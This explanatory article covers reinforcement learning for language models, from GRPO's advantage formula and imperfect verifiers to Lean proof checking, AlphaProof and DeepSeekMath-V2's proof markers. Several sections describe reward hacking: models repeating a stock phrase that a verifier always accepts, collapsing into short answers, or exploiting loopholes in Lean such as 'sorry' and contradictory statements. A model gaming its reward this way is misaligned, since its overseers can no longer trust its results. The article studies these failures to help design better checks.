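# Verifiable and open-ended tasks: why reinforcement learning suits proofs better than itineraries

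## How a score becomes learning, and what makes a task checkable

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use RL after a first stage in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Predicting text teaches a model to write roughly as people write. RL can improve the model beyond that, because a model that makes many attempts will occasionally make an unusually good one, and if the score identifies it, training can make similar attempts more likely.

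Reinforcement learning is only as good as the score it uses. If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a computer program can check it line by line, and mathematicians can rely on the result. No program can tell whether a plan for four days in Lisbon is the one the traveller wanted. Software, medical advice, conversation and fiction fall in between, because a program can check part of an answer's quality but the rest is a matter of judgement. Most theorems have many proofs, so the difference is not that mathematics has one right answer and holidays have many. Explaining it requires some detail about how a score changes a model.

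### From an attempt to an update

A round of training starts with a request, such as a maths problem. The model writes an answer word by word, choosing each word partly at random, so its answers to the same request usually differ. Each answer is called an attempt, and its numerical score is called the reward. The verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a set of rules or another model. A language model that scores or compares answers is called a model judge.

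In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives a typical example in which a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model can reason in any way and puts its final answer in a box. A few lines of code extract the boxed number and compare it with 77, the correct answer. The reward is 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. For a programming exercise, the verifier runs the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and the reward is 1 if every output matches.

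Training then uses the score to update the language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that together determine how probable each possible answer is. For any attempt, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt more probable. Training moves them in that direction if the attempt did well and in the opposite direction if it did badly, and the better or worse the attempt, the bigger the step. In the simplest form of the method, the same score applies to every word of an attempt, so a pointless detour in a successful answer is reinforced along with the rest. Training separates the useful parts from the useless ones only over many attempts.

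"Well" and "badly" need a standard of comparison. A reward of 1 is unremarkable on a problem that the model always solves and very informative on one that it nearly always fails. The name for the reward measured against such a standard is the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its standard from a second model, usually about as large as the first, which learns to estimate the reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with the second model. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same request and measures each against the group:

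advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts for each of about 144,000 questions, and their model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Their rewards came from a reward model, a network trained to estimate how good an answer is, but the formula works equally well on the 0s and 1s of an automatic checker. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first widely used reasoning models, was later trained with GRPO. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proved that with large enough groups GRPO matches an ideal algorithm that is given the model's expected reward at every step.

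If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that, about 0.433, is the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The two large pushes towards the correct attempts balance the six small pushes away from the wrong ones. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A correct attempt gets a larger push when success is rarer. Its advantage is +2.65 if it is the only correct attempt of the eight, but only +0.38 if seven are correct.

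If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, whatever the problem and however reliable the verifier. Bay and Yearick (2026) showed this precisely for rewards of 0 and 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update from one group points from the wrong attempts towards the correct ones, and its size is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 when half of the eight are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all eight get the same reward.

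RL needs a task that the model can sometimes do, because a unanimous group of attempts produces no learning. Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that probability is less than 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for a mid-sized model, Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would have produced no learning at a typical step. On 11% of the problems, the model had either failed or succeeded in all 64 recorded attempts.

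### When every answer is good

Suppose a traveller asks for a four-day itinerary in Lisbon and the model writes four equally good ones. A pass-or-fail check of opening hours and budget would give each a 1, and the model would learn nothing from the group. That is reasonable when the plans are equally good, but it also means the check stops improving the model once its plans are acceptable. A developer who wants better plans needs a finer score, which usually comes from a model judge.

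Suppose the judge gives the four itineraries 7.1, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.1 out of ten. The mean is 7.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so the advantages are 0, −1.41, +1.41 and 0. The third itinerary is reinforced almost as strongly as a correct answer was in the maths example, and the second is discouraged more than twice as strongly as a wrong answer was. These advantages come from differences of a tenth of a mark, which the judge might well reverse on a second reading. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes judges giving different scores to the same response when only its presentation changes, and traces how that inconsistency passes directly into the GRPO advantage.

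Rewards of 0 and 1 largely avoid this problem. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it never magnifies one group much more than another. With finely graded scores, the standard deviation has no such minimum. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme example from recommendation lists, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. If one list in a group contains an item that only one person out of 40 named, the list can receive the same advantage for it as for an item that all 40 named. The paper presents this as a worst case, and one of its training runs with the same kind of reward went well.

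The harm done by magnifying these differences depends on their cause. If the judge's differences of tenths of a point are pure chance, they favour different sorts of itinerary at different times, and their effects roughly cancel over thousands of groups. Training is then slow and erratic, and wastes a lot of computing. If the differences follow some feature of the text, such as a confident tone or an extra paragraph, the resulting updates all push the model in the same direction and add up.

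Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, deliberately produced the second outcome. The model solved grade-school maths problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for length. When every attempt in a group failed, the shortest therefore scored best, by about a quarter of a point. Dividing by the standard deviation stretched these differences to advantages of about ±1.4. Within 40 training steps, the model was giving answers of a few words or less, and its accuracy had dropped from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs. Accuracy rose to 75% when Yu left out the groups whose attempts had all failed or all succeeded. It stayed at 72% in a single run that kept those groups but dropped the division. The models were small and Yu added the penalty for the test, but a larger model collapsed in the same way on harder problems.

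A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Lisbon itineraries would then have advantages of at most 0.01, against 0.75 for a correct answer in the maths group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when scores are finely graded and noisy, and hardly any difference on maths problems with rewards of 0 and 1. The drawback is on hard problems, where a lone success no longer gets extra weight. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. For the itineraries, dropping the division makes the false signal smaller but does not supply a true one.

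### What an imperfect verifier does

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect maths verifier, but real ones make mistakes. Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 where the answer key has 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of one maths dataset in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based system had marked wrong were correct. Model judges tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. The same paper cites tests in which judges, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

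Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one, and assume for now that acceptance depends on nothing else about the answer. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The expected reward is therefore t × 1 + (1 − t) × 0 = t for a correct answer and, by the same calculation, f for a wrong one. The expected gap between them is t − f, which is 1 for a perfect verifier.

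Cai and colleagues' version of the result shows why training still works despite the errors. The expected reward equals f plus (t − f) times the true reward. The added f is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean, leaving the true reward scaled down by a factor of t − f.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2), a gap of 0.7. If a quarter of a large group's attempts are correct, the verifier accepts 37.5% of the group, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.48. Dividing by that standard deviation puts correct attempts on average 1.45 above wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, correct attempts would score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58, a difference of 2.31. The imperfect verifier therefore still moves training in the right direction, but with a signal about three fifths as strong.

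Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this through a whole course of training. In their mathematical model, a positive gap eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, but more slowly, and a gap of 0.5 takes roughly twice as much computing. At a gap of zero, accuracy drifts, and below zero it falls because wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones. They also trained a small model on Python exercises while corrupting the rewards at chosen rates. Its accuracy on new exercises rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

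Their conclusion that noise affects only the speed of learning is a little too optimistic. Random errors mostly slow learning, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, notes that they also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed and the algorithm penalises the model for straying far from its starting point. Real training runs always have a budget, and many have the penalty.

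The most important assumption is that the verifier's errors depend on whether an answer is correct and on nothing else. Cai and colleagues say that errors which depend on an answer's content break this assumption, and a small example shows how badly. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects every wrong answer except a stock phrase with no solution after it, which it always accepts. At the start of training, only 2% of the model's wrong answers are of this kind, so f is 0.02, the gap is 0.88, and anyone who audits the verifier will think it works well.

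But the stock phrase scores 1 every time, while a correct answer scores 0.9 on average. Training reinforces answers that score above the group mean, so the stock phrase becomes more common. As it makes up more of the wrong answers, f rises, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Once it makes up more than nine tenths of them, f exceeds t, the gap turns negative, and further training makes correct answers rarer.

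This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend it. It only has to stumble on the weakness occasionally, and the algorithm then reinforces the outputs that exploit it. A weakness that the model never stumbles on does little damage, so the damage from a verifier's errors depends less on their number than on whether the model can find and repeat them. *Checking the Checkers* reaches this conclusion from the experiments so far, but rates the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere. One of those experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), gave the wrong reward to every output with some chosen property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed down, stalled below its potential, or collapsed.

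For a proof checker, the gap is close to 1, and weaknesses are few and hard to find. Judging itineraries is harder because the judge has to be right about small differences between decent plans, and any consistent preference for something other than a good holiday is an exploitable weakness.

### Four properties that often get confused

People who call a task checkable or open-ended may be referring to any of four properties that vary independently: whether answers can be checked reliably, how many answers are acceptable, whether the request states the whole goal, and whether attempts take few resources and can be repeated.

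A task can be checkable even if it has many acceptable answers. A theorem may have one proof by algebra and another by geometry, and a proof checker accepts both. The term RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 project on training open language models in which Lambert took part. By his account, the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Ground truth" suggests a single correct answer on file. That fits an arithmetic problem, but a programming exercise has any number of correct solutions, so training needs a test that can recognise them. In RLVR, the reward comes from such a test or from a match with a known answer. In the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a model that predicts which answers people will prefer.

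A question can have a single right answer that nobody can check. For example, there was an exact number of fish in Lake Geneva at noon yesterday, but nobody can score a guess at it.

Having many possible answers becomes a problem when the answers differ in quality and nothing measures the difference reliably. If someone only wants to know that a theorem is true, any valid proof is a complete success. But two itineraries can both be free of errors and still differ greatly in value to the traveler. A task is verifiable if an automatic check can reliably tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, even if there are many acceptable answers. It is open-ended if it has many acceptable answers of differing quality and no reliable automatic check of that quality. Training can also reduce variety, even when all correct answers earn the same reward. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues,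 the correct method used most often at the start gradually crowds out the others. This does no harm for proofs, but it is a drawback in tasks where variety is valuable.

Whether a request states the whole goal is a separate question from whether a program can check the answer. A request has an ambiguous goal if it leaves out part of what the person wants, so that the same answer may suit one person and not another. "Find me a cheap hotel" is ambiguous. A program can correctly confirm that a room costs less than 100 euros, but that is not enough for a traveller who wanted to pay 60 and walk to the station. A better check would not help, since only the traveller knows what the request left out. A request can also state the whole goal and still be hard to check. One example is a request for a program that stops on every possible input. A classic result in computer science shows that no general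 procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program does this.

The remaining property is how much time and how many resources a check takes. A clinical trial can settle whether a drug lowers blood pressure about as reliably as anything outside mathematics, but it takes months or years and needs patients. GRPO with 64 attempts per question is impractical for a task like that, even though the result of each trial would be clear.

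| Task | Reliable check? | Acceptable answers | Whole goal stated? | Cheap, repeatable attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the primes below 20 | Yes | One | Yes | Yes |
| Prove a theorem in a formal language | Yes | Many | Yes | Yes |
| Find a drug that lowers blood pressure | Yes, by clinical trial | Several | Mostly | No |
| Count the fish in Lake Geneva at noon yesterday | No | One | Yes | Guesses are cheap, but nothing can score them |
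| Plan "a nice few days in Lisbon" | Only for facts such as opening hours | Many, of differing quality | No | Plans are cheap, trips are not |

The final column of the last row has a limitation. The model can write a thousand itineraries in an afternoon, but the traveller goes on one trip at most, so a judge has to score nearly all of them by estimating how the trip would go. The judge may use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, or give a single overall mark. Either way, the reward is based on a written plan rather than an actual trip.

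In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy offers a shorter list for predicting which tasks AI will automate soonest. A task suits this kind of training if it is resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can reward each attempt). He argues that other tasks have to rely on imitation or on skills carried over from elsewhere. The first two conditions cover how easily attempts can be repeated, and the third roughly corresponds to having a check. None of the three concerns whether the reward captures everything someone wanted. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that time to the second, but the measurement doesn't show whether viewers later regretted watching.

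## Formal proofs checked by a program

Formal proof checking is about as close as RL gets to a perfect verifier. A model can attempt a theorem thousands of times, and a program accepts or rejects each attempt with almost no risk of passing a wrong proof. Google DeepMind used this approach to build AlphaProof, which in 2024 helped earn the first medal-level score by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. Newer provers have since solved every problem in a hard university competition. However, the program only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may not be the statement somebody meant. The model also learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

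### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, their paper on AlphaProof, illustrate Lean with a theorem from elementary logic: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One way to write it is:

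```lean
theorem and_swapped (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line contains the statement. P and Q are propositions, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The second line assumes that P ∧ Q is true and names that assumption h. The third builds a proof of Q ∧ P from the two halves of h, taking the right half first.

Lean treats a statement as a type, like the text and number types in programming, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is much like checking that a program never puts text where a number belongs. If the last line gave the two halves in their original order, it would have a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q, and Lean would reject it. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q are about or whether the theorem is interesting.

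The commands `intro` and `exact` are tactics, small programs that advance a proof by a step while Lean builds the underlying object. Some tactics are more elaborate, such as `linarith`, which searches for a proof of an inequality. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished object whatever produced it. The kernel checks a language model's proof in the same way, so nobody has to trust the model.

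Developers who train a model with Lean have to close two loopholes. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and it lets them add axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. Mathematicians find both useful in unfinished work, but a model in training could use either to earn full reward without a real proof. AlphaProof's developers therefore rejected any step that used `sorry`. They also rechecked every finished proof with the standard Lean software and confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

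After that, a wrong proof can pass only if the kernel itself has a bug. Independent checkers give some protection against this, and a public benchmark of such checkers, Lean Kernel Arena, opened in 2026, according to Lean's news page. Rejecting a valid step is a more common mistake, since the step can exceed the time limit that the developers set for each tactic, but this mostly slows learning down.

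### How AlphaProof learned

Training a program to prove theorems requires a supply of problems as well as a good checker. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, could start every game from the same position. A program learning to prove theorems needs many different problems to start from, and mathematicians have written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language.

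Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team expanded this set to roughly 70,000 examples by adding the model's own successful translations. The model then produced some 80 million formal versions of about a million problems. Experts judged 60% of its translations of 50 IMO problems correct, including 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

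Training worked despite so many translation errors because a bad translation is still a definite mathematical statement. AlphaProof received each statement with a random instruction to prove or disprove it. If the translator had dropped a condition and made a true statement false, AlphaProof could still learn from disproving it.

To look for a proof, AlphaProof combines a neural network with a search. The network reads the current assumptions and goals, proposes some tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new assumptions and goals, from which the network proposes more tactics. The possible continuations branch into a tree far too large to explore in full. Leaving aside an adjustment to the network's probabilities, the search follows the tactic with the highest value of

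Q + c × p × √N ÷ (n + 1)

Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and p is the probability that the network gives the tactic. N counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this point, n counts how often it has tried this one, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose the search has made 100 tries from some point, 96 with a likely tactic (p = 0.6) and 4 with an unlikely one (p = 0.05). The part multiplied by c is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 97, or about 0.06, for the likely tactic and 0.05 × 10 ÷ 5, or 0.10, for the unlikely one. The search will try the unlikely tactic next unless the likely tactic's Q is higher by enough to make up the difference.

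AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it uses, so a shorter proof scores better. When a goal splits into independent parts, only the longest part counts. A proof whose parts take 3 and 10 tactics scores −10, while one whose parts take 6 and 7 scores −7, although both use 13 in total. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

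Proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts go into the training data, where the network learns to predict the tactics they used and the number of steps that remained. Failed attempts are left out. GRPO differs in that it also pushes the model away from its failures, but both methods need problems of suitable difficulty. A scheduling program prioritized statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it lowered the priority of those that AlphaProof always or never solved.

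The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day). Translating the problems into statements for the checker took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

### Training on one problem at a time

Some problems can't be solved with any practical amount of search. For these, AlphaProof has a second round of RL that begins only after it is given the problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time RL. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help, and another program systematically changes the problem's assumptions and goals. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original until it solves the original or runs out of time.

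Lean can check an attempted proof of any well-formed statement, so nobody has to know in advance whether a variant of a statement is true or supply a proof of it.

| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

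The IMO column leaves out geometry, which Lean's main library covered poorly. The other column covers the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. Going from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days uses a thousand times as much computing and raises the success rate by about 15 percentage points on each set. With test-time RL, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% of those in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator also did worst in combinatorics. Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with less useful practice, or the subject may be hard for both systems.

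At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into formal language by hand as soon as the organisers released them. Four of the five required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with some property. Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then proved three problems, including one that only five human contestants had solved, after two to three days of test-time RL on each. Human contestants get nine hours for all six problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

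### Provers in 2026

Two years later, competition problems no longer challenge the best formal provers much. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports their results, as of April, on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Harmonic's prover Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. AxiomProver and Aristotle have also written Lean proofs of solutions to open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Research problems are becoming the more informative test, because provers with perfect scores can't be ranked by those scores.

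OpenAI has released by far the largest collection of such results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, presented ten results on long-standing open problems, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no `sorry`, which rules out openly marked gaps, but a careful reader would also check for added axioms.

The October release was far larger, and Lean covered only part of it. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says Lean proofs cover "many of the proofs" and promises more as it obtains them, but doesn't give a number. The Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI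 accepts that some manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain problems, and that nobody outside the company has verified its claims.

In AlphaProof's training, Lean's checks guided the search for proofs. OpenAI is still adding formal versions of results it has already published, so for those results, at least, it is using Lean only to check finished proofs.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

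A Lean proof guarantees the statement as written in Lean. A person has to read that statement to judge whether it is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, as the software company noze points out in its *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

The two can easily come apart. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A hasty translation might be:

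```lean
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

This statement looks right but is false, because ℕ means the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A prover could refute it immediately, and Lean would correctly accept the refutation. Fermat's theorem would be unaffected, because the translation left out the word "positive".

Errors can also make a statement too easy to prove. If a translator accidentally writes assumptions that contradict each other, for instance that a number is prime, even and greater than 2, any conclusion follows from them. A prover can "solve" a famous problem this way in a few lines. An expert will probably suspect such a short proof, but a subtler error is harder to notice when the proof that exploits it is long.

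Such mistakes also occur when the translation isn't automatic. Google DeepMind maintains *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems in Lean, and the collection's page on Lean Reservoir invites contributors to report and fix what it calls misformalisations.

Hubert and colleagues also used a program to check translations, but their method only works for problems that already have an expert translation. They had a version of AlphaProof with little computing power try to prove that the new translation and the expert one were equivalent. This check has a logical weakness, because any two true statements are equivalent in the sense Lean uses. A strong prover could establish the equivalence of two unrelated theorems by proving each of them separately. A weak prover is less likely to manage that on hard problems, so its success is better evidence that the two statements match.

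A bad translation does little harm in training, since AlphaProof can learn from a statement whether it is true or false. But it can make the result worthless to someone who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true. Even in pure mathematics, a reliable check doesn't ensure that the request covers the whole goal. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, including any new definitions it uses. This is fairly manageable because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

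### Problems the model never solves

The other difficulty is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, and this would be true even if every translation were perfect. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that such training can make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, while leaving its upper limit unchanged.

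Developers often leave out problems that the model rarely or never solves. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), which trained a prover with GRPO using Lean's proof checks as the reward, kept only problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. This is a sensible use of computing, but it excludes the problems that would extend the model's abilities furthest.

An average score can hide the effect. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) examined a training run of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model was tested on the 2025 AIME, 30 olympiad-style questions with whole-number answers that a program could mark without Lean. He labelled a question hard if the model had failed it in all 32 attempts before training, and divided the rest evenly into a medium group, with an initial success rate of 3.8%, and an easy group, with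 22.7%. The overall average rose during training, but most of the gain came from the easy questions. At the end, the model still failed most of the hard questions in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, the usual name for a process in which those with more gain more.

The AIME questions were used only for testing, so the lack of reward on them can't directly explain the result. Instead, what the model learned from other problems carried over poorly to the hardest questions. This is arguably more worrying, because a developer who drops unsolvable problems is relying on that kind of carry-over. *MATH-Beyond* supports this finding. It is a set of school-level problems chosen because open models of up to eight billion parameters fail them even after many attempts, and models that had been through RL also did poorly on it with 1,024 attempts per problem.

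A problem that a model fails to solve in 32 attempts may still be solvable. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail 32 times in a row with probability 0.99³², or about 72%. The model can solve some hard problems, but so rarely that it needs more attempts to produce a success that training can reinforce. Others become solvable because training on different problems changes the same parameters. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often show no progress for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. A long period without successes is weak evidence that a problem will stay unsolved, although Noukhovitch's results suggest that most such problems did stay unsolved in his run.

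As a remedy, Noukhovitch proposes Never Give Up, a training method for the hard problems, which he applies to both mathematics and code. Others give the model outside help. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems, and that most of those problems contributed nothing throughout training. With guidance from a teacher, the model succeeded on some attempts, so training could use those problems.

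AlphaProof's variants are another way around the obstacle. The model can get a reward for solving a variant even when it can't yet solve the original problem. This suits formal mathematics especially well because Lean can check the proof of a variant without an answer key. The method depends on finding variants that lead towards the original problem. After 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof still hadn't solved about four in ten of the past IMO problems. Most of these were presumably in combinatorics, where its success rate was lowest.

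## Proofs in ordinary language marked by a model

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols. Like a proof in Lean, such a proof is either valid or not, but no program can check it line by line. A developer training a model on written proofs therefore needs people or a model judge to mark them, and experts are far too slow to mark the thousands of attempts that RL requires. Written proofs are a good test of model judges because a judge that passes a flawed proof has made a definite mistake, whereas it is much harder to show that a judge has misjudged a poem or a holiday plan.

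### Why matching the final answer is not enough

The simplest automatic check for mathematics compares the model's final answer with an answer key and ignores the reasoning. A model might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4, but fails on almost every other fraction. The model would get full reward, and training would make both the answer and the crossing-out more likely. Over many problems, training would discourage this method because it usually gives wrong answers, but it would not discourage a gap in an argument that never changes the answer.

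Many problems also have no final answer to match. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, so only the argument can be marked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws.

Even when there is a final answer, comparing it with the key can be difficult. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are expressions such as equations and matrices. Rule-based software did not recognise −4ni and −4in as equal, and it rejected a correct infinite product partly because the model had used the letter m where the key had n. The team collected 200 answers on which math-verify, a popular rule-based checker, and OpenAI's o3 model gave different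 verdicts. Two people judged each answer and agreed on 168 of them, and o3 was right in 94% of those. The sample contained only disagreements between the two checkers, so it doesn't show how often math-verify is wrong overall.

The choice of checker greatly affected training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 249,000 problems of this kind. Its average score over several tests rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, as the checker. It rose to only 16.3 with math-verify, and fell to 9.5 with a small model that other researchers had trained to compare answers. On a different training set with mostly numerical answers, all three checkers gave similar results, between 28.7 and 30.5.

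The fall to 9.5 is surprising, because the small checker had agreed with the human verdict on 83% of the 168 difficult cases. With 75 matching answers and 93 that didn't match, that level of agreement means the checker's acceptance rate was at least 60 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the checker's errors had been random, the model should still have learned, only more slowly. Instead, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME dropped from 12.5% to 0.4%. This drop suggests reward hacking, although the comparison alone isn't enough to prove it.

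### Training a marker for proofs

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO, released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. The model writes proofs in ordinary language, and the company published its training method in some detail.

Shao and colleagues started with the marker, which they call the verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had an earlier model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of the solutions. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0.

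A language model, the verifier, was then trained with RL to write a critique of each proof and then mark it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and the experts' mark. For example, if the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the reward was 0.5.

This reward has the same weakness as final-answer matching. The verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the mark with an error that wasn't in the proof, and still earn full reward. To prevent this, experts also marked the critiques, and Shao and colleagues used those marks to train another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors listed in a critique exist and whether they justify the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented error reduced the reward even if the mark was right.

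On proofs set aside for testing, the meta-verifier raised the average quality score of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier also produced the quality scores, some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier tends to accept.

### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

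The verifier's marks could now serve as rewards for a prover, the model that writes the proofs. But when Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The proof mark comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score is 1 minus the distance between that mark and the one the prover gives itself, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the prover's critique of its own work. If the critique gets a full score, the rewards are:

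| Verifier's mark | Prover gives itself 1 | Prover gives itself 0.5 | Prover gives itself 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A prover with a worthless proof earns 0.24 for rating it worthless and nothing for giving it full marks. A partly correct proof earns at least 0.50, however the prover rates it. The prover earns most by finding and repairing the faults in a draft, then giving the repaired proof full marks.

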